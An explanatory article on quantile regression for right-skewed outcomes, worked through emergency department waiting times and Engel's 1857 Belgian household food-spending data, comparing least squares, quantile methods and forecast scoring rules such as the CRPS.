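# Quantile regression for right-skewed outcomes, and how quantile forecasts are turned into full distributions

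## Skewed waiting times, averages and quantiles

Quantile regression is a statistical method for estimating how chosen points of an outcome's distribution depend on other facts about each case. These points might include the median, which half the cases fall below, or the value that 90% of cases fall below. *Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2017) describes how Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett began work on the method in the mid-1970s and published it in 1978. Least squares, a much older related method, estimates an average. Estimates of the median and the average are similar for many outcomes but usually differ for waiting times.

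Waiting times in American emergency departments are right-skewed. In 2022, the mean wait to see a clinician was 38.1 minutes and the median was 16.0, according to the CDC's *National Hospital Ambulatory Medical Care Survey*, a sample survey. Among visits with a known wait, about 82% of patients waited less than an hour and about 2% waited four hours or more. A patient who is told only the 38-minute mean will probably wait much less than that, and can't work out the chance of waiting four hours. The survey's last published year is 2022, and *A Comparison of Emergency Department Visit Data* (Schappert, Alford and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey as discontinued.

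### Ten waits

Ten invented waits, in minutes, are enough to show most of what follows:

10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50, 70, 110, 330

The ten waits add up to 700 minutes, so the mean is 70. The median is 35, halfway between the fifth and sixth values. Seven of the ten patients waited less than the mean and only two waited longer. The list is right-skewed, meaning it has a longer tail of high values than of low ones, which usually puts the mean above the median. Waits are skewed this way because nobody can wait less than zero minutes, while there is no comparable upper limit.

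Now let the last patient wait 630 minutes instead of 330.

| | Longest wait 330 | Longest wait 630 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 91 | 179 |
| Median | 35 | 35 |
| 0.9 quantile | 110 | 110 |

The last row is a quantile, which is defined using the cumulative distribution function (CDF). The CDF gives the probability of an outcome at or below each value y, written F(y) = P(Y ≤ y). For the ten waits, this is the share at or below y, so F(50) = 0.7 and F(110) = 0.9. The quantile at level τ is the value with a share τ of outcomes at or below it. In a short list, more than one value can qualify. Every number from 110 to just below 330 has nine of the ten waits at or below it, and Koenker follows the usual convention of taking the smallest, which gives 110. (That convention would make the median 30, but this example keeps the more familiar midpoint, 35.) The wide gap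 between 110 and 330 shows how imprecisely ten waits determine the upper end of a distribution.

Health services already publish waits as quantiles. Canada's health statistics body, CIHI, explains the 90th percentile, or 0.9 quantile, as the maximum time that 90% of patients waited. In Australia in 2024–25, half of patients saw a clinician within 18 minutes and 90% within 1 hour 58 minutes, according to AIHW's *Emergency department care*. NHS England's *Provisional Accident and Emergency Quality Indicators for England, May 2026, by provider* (2026) puts the median time to treatment at 1 hour 1 minute and the 0.95 quantile at 5 hours 32 minutes. The countries define waits differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the skew is clear within each country. In England, the 0.95 quantile is 271 minutes above the median, while even a wait of zero would be only 61 minutes below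 it.

A forecaster usually knows something about the patient or the hour, and wants the distribution among similar cases. Suppose that five of the ten patients came at quiet times and waited 10, 20, 30, 50 and 110 minutes, and that the other five came at busy times and waited 15, 25, 40, 70 and 330. The conditional mean is the average outcome among cases with the same predictor values, which is 44 minutes for quiet arrivals and 96 for busy ones. A conditional quantile is a quantile of the outcomes among those same cases, so the conditional medians are 30 and 40 minutes. The mean wait is therefore 52 minutes longer at busy times, while the median wait is 10 minutes longer. Both comparisons are valid, but most of the 52-minute difference comes from the one patient who waited 330 minutes.

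### Why least squares gives the average

Least squares chooses the forecast with the smallest average squared error. That this forecast is the mean takes only a few lines to prove. Let μ be the mean of the outcome Y, and let a be any forecast. Write the error as Y − a = (Y − μ) + (μ − a), square it and take the average:

E(Y − a)² = E(Y − μ)² + 2(μ − a)·E(Y − μ) + (μ − a)²

The middle term is zero because deviations from the mean average to zero. The first term doesn't depend on a, so the choice of a affects only (μ − a)², which is zero when a = μ and positive otherwise. For the ten waits, the average squared error is 8,325 + (a − 70)². A forecast of 35 gives 9,550, while a forecast of 70 gives the minimum, 8,325.

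The same argument applies separately at each value of the predictors, so least squares estimates the conditional mean. If the analyst fits a straight line but the true conditional means don't lie on one, least squares returns the line closest to them in average squared distance.

The proof doesn't assume a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. Linear regression can therefore estimate the mean of skewed waits, although people often say it requires normal data. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) states that the mean uniquely minimizes expected squared error for every distribution with finite variance, however skewed. Normality matters for other things, such as exact confidence intervals in small samples and ranges for individual outcomes. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) restates the general result that, under mild conditions, a whole family of losses called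 the Bregman class, which includes squared error, leads to the mean, and that a different family leads to quantiles.

Absolute error belongs to the second family. Raising a forecast by one minute reduces the error by a minute for every wait above it and increases the error by a minute for every wait below it, so the average error is lowest at the median, where the two groups are equal in number. For the ten waits, the average absolute error is 50 minutes for any forecast between 30 and 40, and 60 minutes for a forecast of 70. Quantile regression extends this to other quantile levels with the pinball loss, which weights errors differently depending on whether the wait is above or below the forecast.

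Forecasting the mean when the median is the right target can make a well-informed forecaster score worse than an uninformed one. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 days of a volatile, right-skewed asset value and scored three forecasters. The first knew the process and forecast the true conditional mean every day, the second always forecast 5, and the third always forecast 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 22.73 and 7.61. On absolute error, the scores were 0.97, 4.35 and 0.96, so the forecaster who always said 0.05 came first. Forecasting the conditional median minimizes expected absolute error, and in this simulation the conditional median is only 0.455 times the conditional mean. When the informed forecaster switched to the median, its absolute error fell to 0.86.

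### What follows for skewed data

In the table above, a single long wait moved one average. In a regression, it moves the whole line and so changes the forecasts for other patients. Suppose the ten patients, in the order listed, found 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 people ahead of them. The least-squares line rises by about 23.5 minutes per person ahead, and its forecast for the patient with one person ahead is −36 minutes. If the longest wait changes from 330 to 630 minutes, the line becomes steeper. The forecast for a patient with ten people ahead rises by 104 minutes, and the forecast for a patient with one person ahead falls by 44, to about −79. This happens partly because a straight line suits these numbers badly. But squaring also gives the largest error so much weight that the line fits short waits less accurately in order to get closer to one long wait.

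Koenker describes means and variances as global features of a distribution, strongly influenced by the tail, and quantiles as local ones. Probability can shift around above the median without changing it, as long as none of it crosses to the other side. This is useful but easy to oversell, because the median of the ten waits is stable only in the sense that it ignores how long the longest wait was. In *Measuring geographical disparities in waiting times for community-based specialist care*, Murad, Myers and colleagues (2025) explain that Israeli officials report median waits for specialists to neutralise the "long tail" of very long waits, such as those for the most popular physicians. The median makes sense for comparing regions, but a patient who wants one of those physicians needs a higher quantile. The researchers also ran their models at quantile levels up to 0.9.

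The second consequence is that the fit does not describe the spread. Least squares gives one number for each set of predictor values, but two departments with the same mean wait can have very different probabilities of a four-hour wait. The usual remedy is to add a standard deviation and assume a normal distribution, which gives a symmetric interval around the mean. For the ten waits, an interval of two standard deviations either side of the mean runs from −112 to 252 minutes. Most of the lower half is negative, which is impossible for a wait, and the longest wait is above the upper limit.

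In *Probabilistic Forecasting of Patient Waiting Times in an Emergency Department*, Arora, Taylor and Mak (2020) studied 334,635 less urgent patients at a large British hospital. Their waits from registration to treatment were right-skewed, with a mean of 86.9 minutes and a standard deviation of 64.9. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation implies about a 9% chance that treatment starts before the patient has registered. These figures pool all the patients. A regression with good predictors would narrow the spread, but it wouldn't make the remaining errors symmetric.

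Analysts have two common ways round this, and both change what is being estimated. One is to fit the logarithm of the wait and convert back, which rules out negative forecasts. But for the ten waits, the average of the logs converts back to 40 minutes, which is neither the mean nor the median. (The median of the logs does convert back to the median, and the same holds for any quantile and any transformation that preserves order, apart from small differences due to midpoints.) The other way is to delete the long waits. *Predicting Waiting Times for Medical Tasks in a Pediatric Hospital* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2025) does this with waits for tests and scans in Beijing. It discards as noise any wait more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the distance between the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles) above the upper quartile, because some families check in, leave, and come back hours or a day later,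 so the record is not a true wait. But the rule would also discard equally long waits by families who stayed the whole time. Applied to the ten waits, it removes everything above 145 minutes, and the mean drops from 70 to 41.

### Heavy tails

A right-skewed distribution is lopsided, with a longer tail on the right. A heavy tail is a stronger property. It means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. The exponential distribution, a standard model for waits, is right-skewed but not heavy-tailed.

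The Pareto distribution shows what a heavy tail can do to an average. Economists first used it for wealth. It has a smallest value m and a tail index α, and for any y above m

P(Y > y) = (m/y)^α

Doubling y multiplies this probability by 2^−α, whatever the value of y. With α = 1.5, someone who has waited 70 minutes has a 35% chance of reaching 140, and someone who has waited 700 has the same chance of reaching 1,400. Under an exponential distribution with a mean of 70 minutes, the first chance is 37% and the second is about 1 in 22,000.

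Averages then depend on whether a sum over the tail converges. For a positive outcome the mean is the area under P(Y > y). Here that is m plus the integral of (m/y)^α from m upwards, and the integral is finite only if α is greater than 1. The average of Y² involves the integral of 2y·(m/y)^α, which is finite only if α is greater than 2. So the variance is infinite when the tail index is 2 or less, and the mean is infinite when it is 1 or less. The quantiles, m·(1 − τ)^(−1/α), are finite at every level below 1. With m = 10 minutes:

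| Tail index α | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | 0.9 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 21.5 |
| 1.5 | 30 | infinite | 15.9 | 46.4 |
| 1 | infinite | undefined | 20 | 100 |

In the middle row, the mean exists, but the sample average approaches it slowly and jumps whenever a new extreme value arrives. In the bottom row, there is no mean for the sample average to approach or for least squares to estimate.

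Hospital waits have a finite mean and variance because, in practice, they have a ceiling. Arora and colleagues, for example, dropped every wait of 14 hours or more as highly unlikely. Descriptions of the shape below the ceiling differ. Murad and colleagues call waiting times heavy-tailed, while Guo and colleagues found an exponential pattern, though only after cutting the longest waits from their data. Infinite means and variances matter more when someone fits a formula to the tail and extends it beyond the data, because the fitted tail index then determines whether the resulting distribution has a finite mean.

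### When the average is the right target

The mean is still the right target whenever the quantity of interest is a total. Ten patients with a mean wait of 70 minutes spend 700 minutes in the waiting room, but multiplying the median of 35 minutes by ten gives only half that. If each hour of waiting costs the hospital a fixed amount, the expected cost per patient is that amount times the mean wait in hours. The patient who waited 330 minutes should raise this figure, because the hospital pays for those minutes too.

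Workload also depends on the mean. Little's law states that in a queue that is stable over the long run, the average number of people waiting equals the arrival rate times the mean wait. With six arrivals an hour and a mean wait of 70 minutes, an average of seven people are waiting. A manager who used the median wait instead would plan for only three or four chairs. The overall mean can also be calculated from the means and sizes of groups (the means of 44 and 96 minutes for quiet and busy periods average to 70), which is not generally possible with medians.

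The English health service has tried the mean as a performance measure. According to the Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times*, 14 hospital trusts began field tests of new standards in May 2019, starting with mean time in the emergency department alongside the existing four-hour target. An advantage of the mean is that every minute counts, whereas once a patient has passed four hours, faster care no longer improves performance against the target. The mean still has all the faults above as a forecast for one patient.

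### Judging a forecast of the whole distribution

Quantile and full-distribution forecasts need checks other than average error. One is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall below a forecast quantile, which should equal the quantile's level. Suppose a hospital forecasts the 0.9 quantile of each patient's wait for 1,000 patients, and 870 of them wait less than their forecast. Coverage is 0.87, so the forecasts were somewhat too low. If the waits are independent, chance would typically move coverage by about 0.01 either way, so a shortfall of 0.03 is unlikely to be due to chance.

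Good coverage is necessary but proves little by itself. A hospital could tell a random nine in ten patients to expect a wait of at most a week, and tell the rest to expect no wait. Its coverage would be almost exactly 0.9, but its forecasts would be worthless.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is harder to fool. It compares the forecast CDF, F, with the outcome y that occurred:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

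The term 1{z ≥ y} is 0 when z is below the outcome y and 1 otherwise, so it is the CDF of a forecaster who knew the outcome. The CRPS is the squared difference between this CDF and the forecast CDF, integrated over z. It has the same units as the outcome, and lower scores are better. On average, no forecast scores better than the true distribution, provided that distribution has a finite mean. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one value, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so single-number forecasts and full distributions can be compared on the same scale.

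Take the ten waits as a forecast, each with probability 0.1, and suppose the next patient waits 50 minutes. Below 50 the gap is F itself, which climbs from 0.1 to 0.6:

5 × (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.4²) + 10 × (0.5² + 0.6²) = 7.6

Above 50 the gap is 1 − F, which falls from 0.3 to 0.1 over longer and longer stretches:

20 × 0.3² + 40 × 0.2² + 220 × 0.1² = 5.6

The score is 13.2 minutes. A flat forecast of the median, 35, would have scored 15, and a flat forecast of the mean, 70, would have scored 20.

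The stretch between 110 and 330 minutes contributes only the last term in that sum, 220 × 0.1². Moving the longest wait in the forecast from 330 to 630 minutes almost doubles it, but raises the score only from 13.2 to 16.2. Two forecasts can therefore differ greatly in the far tail and still have similar average scores over ordinary patients. Coverage at a high level, such as 0.95 or 0.99, is a more direct check of the tail, but it requires many patients because only one in twenty or one in a hundred should exceed the forecast.

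## Fitting a line through a quantile: food spending in Belgian households

Minimizing absolute error gives the median because it penalizes each minute of overestimation and underestimation equally. Often one kind of error is worse. A clinic that tells patients how long they will wait may be much more concerned about underestimating the wait than overestimating it. It should then quote a time that most waits fall below, and which quantile to use depends on the ratio of the two penalties.

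The pinball loss turns this into a formula. For a quantile level τ between 0 and 1, a forecast a and an outcome y, the loss is

τ·(y − a) if y is above a

(1 − τ)·(a − y) if y is below a

At τ = 0.5 both weights are one half, and the best forecast is the median. At τ = 0.75, every minute by which a wait exceeds the forecast costs 0.75, and every minute by which it falls short costs 0.25. Here is the total loss for three forecasts of the ten waits (10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50, 70, 110 and 330 minutes):

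| Forecast | Minutes above it, summed | Minutes below it, summed | Total loss at τ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 360 | 160 | 310 |
| 70 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 110 | 220 | 620 | 320 |

The forecast of 70 wins, and 70 is the 0.75 quantile, the smallest value with at least 75% of the ten waits at or below it. (That it equals the mean is a coincidence.)

Moving the forecast up from 70 by one minute lowers the loss by 0.75 for each of the two longer waits and raises it by 0.25 for each of the other eight, a net increase of 0.5. Moving it down by one minute lowers the loss by 0.25 for each of seven waits and raises it by 0.75 for each of three, again a net increase of 0.5. These changes depend only on how many waits fall on each side of the forecast, not on how far away the long waits are.

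The general proof is the same count with probabilities in place of patients. If F is the CDF of the outcome, the expected loss is

L(a) = τ ∫ₐ^∞ (y − a) dF(y) + (1 − τ) ∫₋∞^a (a − y) dF(y)

Raising a slightly lowers the first term in proportion to the probability above a, and raises the second in proportion to the probability at or below it:

L′(a) = −τ·(1 − F(a)) + (1 − τ)·F(a) = F(a) − τ

The slope is negative while F(a) is less than τ and positive once F(a) is greater, so the minimum is where F(a) = τ, which is the definition of the quantile. This holds for a distribution of any shape. If several values satisfy the condition, they all give the same loss. For example, at τ = 0.9, the total loss for the ten waits is 260 for every forecast from 110 to 330 minutes.

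As Koenker explains in *Quantile Regression* (2005), a forecaster for whom an underestimate is three times as bad as an overestimate of the same size should choose the 75th percentile. In general, the quantile level τ is the penalty per unit of underestimation divided by the sum of the penalties per unit of underestimation and overestimation, so a ratio of ten to one gives a τ of about 0.91.

The pinball loss can also score existing forecasts. Averaging it over all quantile levels from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives exactly the CRPS. When the ten waits served as a forecast for a patient who waited 50 minutes, the CRPS was 13.2, so the average pinball loss was 6.6. If a forecast consists of only a few quantiles, the same calculation gives an approximate CRPS.

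### From a number to a line

Sorting the waits and counting gives a quantile, but this stops working with several predictors, because hardly any two patients share the same values of all of them. Minimizing a loss requires no sorting, and Koenker treats replacing sorting with optimization as the key idea of the method.

Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, put a linear function of the predictors where the single forecast had been. With one predictor x, the method chooses an intercept b₀ and a slope b₁ to minimize

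Σ ρτ(yᵢ − b₀ − b₁xᵢ)

where ρτ(u) is the pinball loss for an error of u. Each level τ has its own minimization, and so its own intercept and slope.

For the ten patients with 1 to 10 people ahead of them, the least-squares line started at an impossible −36 minutes. The median line is −10 + 10x, which gives 0 minutes for the patient with one person ahead and 90 for the patient with ten. The line for the 0.75 quantile runs from about 1 minute to 124. Changing the longest wait from 330 to 630 minutes, which tilted the least-squares line, doesn't move either quantile line, because that wait is above both lines either way.

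Least squares has a closed formula for its coefficients, and quantile regression doesn't, because the pinball loss has a corner at zero. But the problem becomes an easy one after a small trick. Split each error into two parts that can't be negative: uᵢ, the amount by which the outcome is above the line, and vᵢ, the amount by which it is below. Then minimize

τ·Σuᵢ + (1 − τ)·Σvᵢ, subject to b₀ + b₁xᵢ + uᵢ − vᵢ = yᵢ for every i

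The objective and constraints are linear, so this is a linear program, which computers solve routinely. At the solution, uᵢ and vᵢ are never both positive, because reducing both by the same amount would still satisfy the equation and would lower the objective. At least one solution always lies at a corner of the permitted region, where the line passes exactly through as many observations as it has coefficients. The median line above passes through the patients with three and eight people ahead.

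About a share τ of the observations ends up below the line, and the reason is the one-minute argument again. Suppose that N of the n observations are below the fitted line and Z are exactly on it. Raising the whole line slightly costs 1 − τ for each of the N + Z observations on or below it and saves τ for each of the others. If the line is already the best one, this can't be an improvement, so N + Z is at least τn. Lowering the line shows in the same way that N is at most τn. Together:

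N/n ≤ τ ≤ (N + Z)/n

A fitted line with two coefficients normally passes through two observations, so in a sample of 235 the share below it is within 1 percentage point of τ. This argument needs an intercept, because without one the line can't move up or down without tilting.

The guarantee covers only the sample as a whole, so a line can meet it and still fit badly. Of the ten patients, four are above the median line and four below, as the guarantee requires. But the four above are the two with the fewest people ahead and the two with the most, while the four below are all in the middle. A straight line doesn't suit these waits at any level. Angrist and Pischke, in a textbook chapter also called *Quantile Regression*, point out that the method is still useful when the true quantiles don't lie on a line, much as least squares is for the mean. That seems right for summarizing how the distribution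 changes, but anyone forecasting waits for the busiest hour should check coverage in the busiest hours separately.

*Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing* (Newey and Powell, 1987) proposed a related method that applies the same unequal weights to squared errors. The values it estimates are called expectiles. They are easier to compute than quantiles, but they don't correspond to a fixed share of cases, and they depend on how extreme the largest and smallest values are. The 0.75 expectile of the ten waits is 113 minutes, and it rises to 188 minutes if the longest wait is 630.

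Fitting a line by absolute error is older than least squares, which Legendre published in 1805. In 1757 the Jesuit scholar Rudjer Boscovich wanted to know how far the Earth bulges at the equator, and had five measurements of the length of a degree of latitude, from Quito to Lapland. He proposed the line with the smallest sum of absolute errors among those whose errors add up to zero. Laplace later computed the solution as a weighted median. Francis Edgeworth recognized that Boscovich's estimator mixed mean and median methods, and in 1888 he dropped the condition on the sum of the errors. *On Boscovich's Estimator* (Koenker and Bassett, 1985) quotes a description of the estimator as a "remarkable hybrid". Edgeworth's method was hard to compute by hand and was little used until the 1950s, when researchers recognized it as a linear program. Koenker knows of nobody before the 1970s who was interested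 in regression at levels other than the median. When he applied quantile regression to Boscovich's five measurements, only four of the ten lines through pairs of points were solutions at any level. Five observations can reveal little about separate quantiles, since one line is the solution for every level up to 0.21 and another for every level from 0.21 to 0.48.

### Income and food in 235 households

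In 1857 Ernst Engel, who ran the statistical bureau of Saxony, published an article arguing that the poorer a family is, the larger the share of its budget it spends on food. Economists still call this Engel's law. Engel worked from tables, since regression was decades away, but the household budgets he used have become the standard teaching example for quantile regression. *Engel (1857) food expenditure data*, a page in the documentation of the Python statistics library statsmodels, lists annual income and annual food spending in Belgian francs for 235 working-class Belgian households. Some of these households may not have been Belgian, because Engel drew on 199 Belgian budgets and 36 from workers across Europe, which also add up to 235.

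Koenker's *Quantile Regression in R* fits lines to these data at several quantile levels, and statsmodels' *Quantile regression* gives the same slopes along with the least-squares line. The last two columns below show the fitted values at the 10th and 90th percentiles of household income.

| Line | Intercept | Slope | Food spending at income 504.5 | Food spending at income 1,539 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
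| 0.05 quantile | 124.9 | 0.343 | 298 | 653 |
| Median | 81.5 | 0.560 | 364 | 944 |
| 0.95 quantile | 64.1 | 0.709 | 422 | 1,155 |
| Least squares | 147.5 | 0.485 | 392 | 894 |

The quantile lines spread apart as income rises. With each extra franc of income, the 0.05 quantile of food spending rises by 34 centimes and the 0.95 quantile by 71. The gap between them grows from 124 francs among the poorer households to 502 among the richer ones. A plausible reason is that poor families have to eat but have little money to spend, while richer families can spend a lot on food or put the money elsewhere. The least-squares slope of 0.485 doesn't show this spread. Koenker also tested whether the slopes at the 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 levels could be equal. If they were, differences this large would turn up by chance about once in four million samples.

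The data compare different households at different incomes, so they can't show that a household that spends little on food would put 34 centimes of an extra franc towards it. That conclusion holds only if households keep their place in the ranking when their incomes change, an assumption that economists call rank invariance.

The spread is also asymmetric, but skewed in the opposite direction from waiting times. Among the richer households, the 0.05 quantile is 290 francs below the median and the 0.95 quantile is 212 francs above it, so the longer tail is on the low side. Quantile regression doesn't require us to specify the direction of the skew in advance.

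The least-squares line fits the poorest households badly. At an income of 504.5 francs it predicts spending of 392 francs, which is above the 0.75 quantile line at 387, so more than three quarters of households with that income would spend less than the forecast. At an income of 400 francs, it is even above the 0.85 quantile line. Extreme skew can put a mean above the 0.75 quantile, but spending at these incomes is close to symmetric, with the 0.05 quantile 66 francs below the median and the 0.95 quantile 58 above, so the problem is the line. Koenker traces it to two households that spent unusually little on food. Their incomes are very high, so they pull the high-income end of the line down and tilt the low-income end up, just as one 330-minute wait pushed another patient's forecast below zero.

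A rough check supports this. The mean of any distribution is the average of all its quantiles, so if straight lines described every quantile well, the average of the quantile slopes should be close to the least-squares slope. In the statsmodels example, the slopes at ten evenly spaced levels from 0.05 to 0.95 average 0.548, noticeably more than the least-squares slope of 0.485.

Straight quantile lines with different slopes must cross somewhere. Here, the 0.35 line is above the 0.45 line at incomes below about 390 francs, an error known as quantile crossing.

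### Taking logarithms instead

Many analysts would deal with the fan by taking logarithms and using least squares. If spending varies by the same percentage at every income, the spread is constant on a log scale. Koenker plots the Engel data with both variables in logs, and the result looks much more like a textbook regression with equal spread, although some asymmetry remains. Logs probably don't remove the fan entirely, because the ratio of the 0.95 quantile to the 0.05 quantile would then have to be the same at all incomes, and in the straight-line fits above it rises from 1.42 to 1.77.

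The trouble comes when someone converts the forecasts back into francs or minutes. Suppose the model is log y = xb + e, where xb is the fitted part and e is an error that averages zero. Then y = exp(xb)·exp(e), and the conditional mean is

E(y | x) = exp(xb)·E(exp(e) | x)

The last factor is greater than 1 whenever e varies, because the exponential function curves upwards, so a positive error raises exp(e) by more than an equal negative error lowers it. exp(xb) alone therefore underestimates the mean. It is the geometric mean, which *Evaluating the administration costs of biologic drugs* describes as often close to the median. When the errors are normal on the log scale, it is exactly the median. People often misread it as the mean. In a medical example from *Back-transformations in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026), an average log risk ratio of 0.58 converts back to 1.79, which is the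 median effect, not the average one.

There are two standard corrections. If e is normal with variance σ², the missing factor is exp(σ²/2), as *Statistical models for the analysis of skewed healthcare cost data* sets out. The logs of the ten waits have a variance of 0.95 and their average converts back to 40 minutes, so the corrected mean is 40 × exp(0.475), or about 65 minutes, reasonably close to the true 70. The other correction, smearing, doesn't assume normality and estimates the factor as the average of exp(e) over the errors in the sample.

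Smearing with a single factor assumes that the spread of the logs is the same for all observations. Suppose waits are log-normal with a median of 40 minutes at both quiet and busy times, but the standard deviation of the logs is 0.5 at quiet times and 1 at busy times. The mean waits are then 45 and 66 minutes. Smearing multiplies both medians by the same factor, so it forecasts the same mean for both. This error arises when data still fan out after taking logs.

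The true quantiles of the log wait convert back to minutes without correction, because a wait is at or below q exactly when its log is at or below log q. An analyst can therefore fit the 0.9 quantile of the log wait and take the exponential to get a forecast in minutes that can never be negative. But a straight line in log minutes is a curve in minutes, so quantile regression gives different forecasts with and without logs, and the analyst still has to decide which shape suits the data.

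Logs also have a practical drawback. Like many guides, *Modelling count, bounded and skewed continuous outcomes in physical activity research* notes that the log of zero is undefined, and that a transformation can leave data more skewed than before. If a nurse sees a patient on arrival, the wait is zero, and quantile regression on the untransformed waits can include that patient without adjustment.

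### How precisely data determine a quantile

Quantile regression uses less of the information in the data than least squares does, and for some distributions this is expensive. In a large sample of n independent outcomes, the variance of an estimated quantile is approximately

τ(1 − τ) / (n f²)

where f is the density of the outcome at that quantile, meaning the share of cases per minute (or per franc) in its neighbourhood. The formula comes from two steps. The share of a sample that falls below the true quantile varies by chance around τ, with variance τ(1 − τ)/n, like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. To turn an error in the share into an error in minutes, divide by f. Where cases are dense, a small shift in the quantile takes in many of them, so an error of 1 percentage point is worth only a few seconds. Where cases are sparse, the same error may be worth an hour.

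For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the density at the median is 1/(σ√(2π)). The formula then gives a variance of πσ²/(2n) for the sample median, compared with σ²/n for the mean. The mean's variance is 2/π, or about 64%, of the median's, so a median from 1,000 normally distributed cases is about as precise as a mean from 637.

Waits are not normal, and the comparison changes with the shape. If they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 70 minutes, the formula gives these standard errors for a sample of 1,000 patients:

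| Level | Quantile (minutes) | Standard error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 48.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 161 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 322 | 22 |

The mean also has a standard error of 2.2 minutes, so here the median is just as precise in absolute terms. The upper quantiles are less precise. Between the median and the 0.99 quantile, τ(1 − τ) falls from 0.25 to about 0.01, which by itself would make the estimate more precise. But f falls to a fiftieth of its value, and the formula divides by f². The lowest quantiles are the most precise, because short waits are so common. In right-skewed data, the high quantiles, which are usually the ones people want, are the least precise.

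The median becomes more precise than the mean when the tails are heavy enough. For example, a Pareto distribution with a smallest value of 10 minutes and a tail index of 1.5 has infinite variance. The standard error of its sample mean is infinite at every sample size, while that of the median from 1,000 cases is about a third of a minute. The median can also be more precise when the variance is finite. Koenker recounts that Edgeworth considered data drawn half from one normal distribution and half from a wider one with the same centre. Edgeworth found that the median is more precise once the wider distribution has more than 2.25 times the standard deviation of the other. Bassett and Koenker also suggested estimators for the linear model that are about as efficient as least squares when errors are normal and much more efficient for many other error distributions.

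In regression, the analyst also has to estimate f to report a standard error, and the result depends on the estimation method. For the median slope in the Engel data, one of the methods in Koenker's R package gives a standard error of 0.028, while statsmodels gives 0.013, for the same slope of 0.560 and the same 235 households. The main finding doesn't depend on this choice. The interval for the slope at the 0.05 level is 0.343 to 0.390 in the R package and 0.269 to 0.418 in statsmodels, and both lie below either interval for the median slope.

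## Waits at a British emergency department: least squares against quantile methods

An emergency department can see 50,000 or more patients a year, so sampling error is a much smaller problem there than with 235 household budgets. In *Characterizing Waiting Room Time, Treatment Time, and Boarding Time*, Ding, McCarthy and colleagues (2010) used a year of records from four American university hospitals. They split each visit into waiting-room time, treatment time and boarding time (when a patient who needs admission waits for a bed on a ward), and used quantile regression to forecast the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles of each. Across the four hospitals, the 0.9 quantile ranged from 105 to 222 minutes for waiting-room time and from about 6 hours to more than 20 for boarding time.

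Sun and colleagues (2012) also used quantile regression, to forecast the time from triage, the first assessment of how urgent a case is, to seeing a doctor. They forecast the median and one high quantile, whose level Arora and colleagues give as 0.95 and Taheri-Shirazi, Namdar and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging*, give as 0.9. Taheri-Shirazi and colleagues report a median absolute error of 9.2 minutes for patients in the second priority class and 12.9 minutes for those in the third.

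Ang, Kwasnick and colleagues (2016), in *Accurate Emergency Department Wait Time Prediction*, returned to least squares. Their method, Q-Lasso, chooses coefficients β to minimize

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − βᵀxᵢ)² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

Q-Lasso minimizes the average squared error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The penalty sets the coefficients of weak predictors to exactly zero, so an analyst can start from a long list of candidate predictors. The Q stands for queueing theory, which supplies some of the predictors, such as the number of patients ahead divided by the rate at which staff treat them. With 12 patients ahead and a rate of 6 an hour, that ratio is 2 hours.

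In data from four hospitals, Q-Lasso predicted waits more accurately than quantile regression or the rolling averages of recent waits that hospitals commonly publish. The San Mateo Medical Center in California put Q-Lasso forecasts on its website and in its triage room. Their mean squared error was over 30% lower than the best rolling average would have had. A 30% cut in mean squared error is only about a 16% cut in its square root, which is measured in minutes. Xavier (2017), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that the forecasts at the test hospitals were still off by between 17 minutes and an hour.

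This result may not count against quantile regression, because the methods may have had different targets. Ang and colleagues attribute most of Q-Lasso's advantage to fewer underestimates, and Xavier adds that its errors tend to be overestimates. When waits are right-skewed, any good forecast of the mean is too high more often than too low, while a median forecast is too low for half of the patients. So if the rival forecasts were medians, comparing them by squared error gave Q-Lasso an advantage. A hospital that wants fewer underestimates can also choose a quantile level above 0.5. *Predicting waiting time to treatment for emergency department patients* uses quantile regression because patients mind underprediction and overprediction differently, and argues for counting underpredicted waits alongside the usual error measures.

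### The British data

Arora and colleagues ran least squares and quantile methods on the same patients and scored both single-number forecasts and whole distributions. Gürlek, de Véricourt and Lee (2024) fitted named distributions to waits at an American hospital. They call Arora and colleagues' study the only earlier one to forecast a distribution of waits.

The British hospital recorded 454,983 visits from 2014 to 2018. Arora and colleagues removed 102,805 of them (23%) because of missing fields, impossible times or ages, or waits of 14 hours or more. Of the remaining visits, 334,635 (95%) were by less urgent patients, a group that includes people with major injuries and excludes only those whom doctors see with priority on arrival. These patients waited an average of 86.9 minutes from registration to treatment. The researchers fitted each method to visits from 2014 to 2017 and tested it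 on visits from 2018.

The researchers made one forecast for each patient at registration. Most patients (281,910) then had an initial assessment, and for them the researchers made a second forecast of the remaining wait, which averaged 72.5 minutes.

At registration, the predictors covered the calendar (hour, weekday, month and holidays), the patient's age and sex, the number of staff on duty and the state of the department. The last group was the largest and included the number of patients at each stage of a visit, how many of them had come by ambulance, how many patients had stayed more than four hours during the previous day, and the average waits at the same hour over the previous week. After the assessment, the predictors also included the triage class, the reason for the visit and a code for the resources the patient would need. Every method received the same information.

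Age was the most important predictor, probably because the hospital has a separate emergency ward for children, who waited 77 minutes on average, compared with 90 for everyone else. The number of staff wasn't among the top 20 predictors, and Xavier describes a similarly surprising result for nurses in the Q-Lasso study. Staffing may still matter, because hospitals schedule more staff when they expect more patients, so the hour and the workload already contain much of the same information.

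### How a quantile regression forest weights past waits

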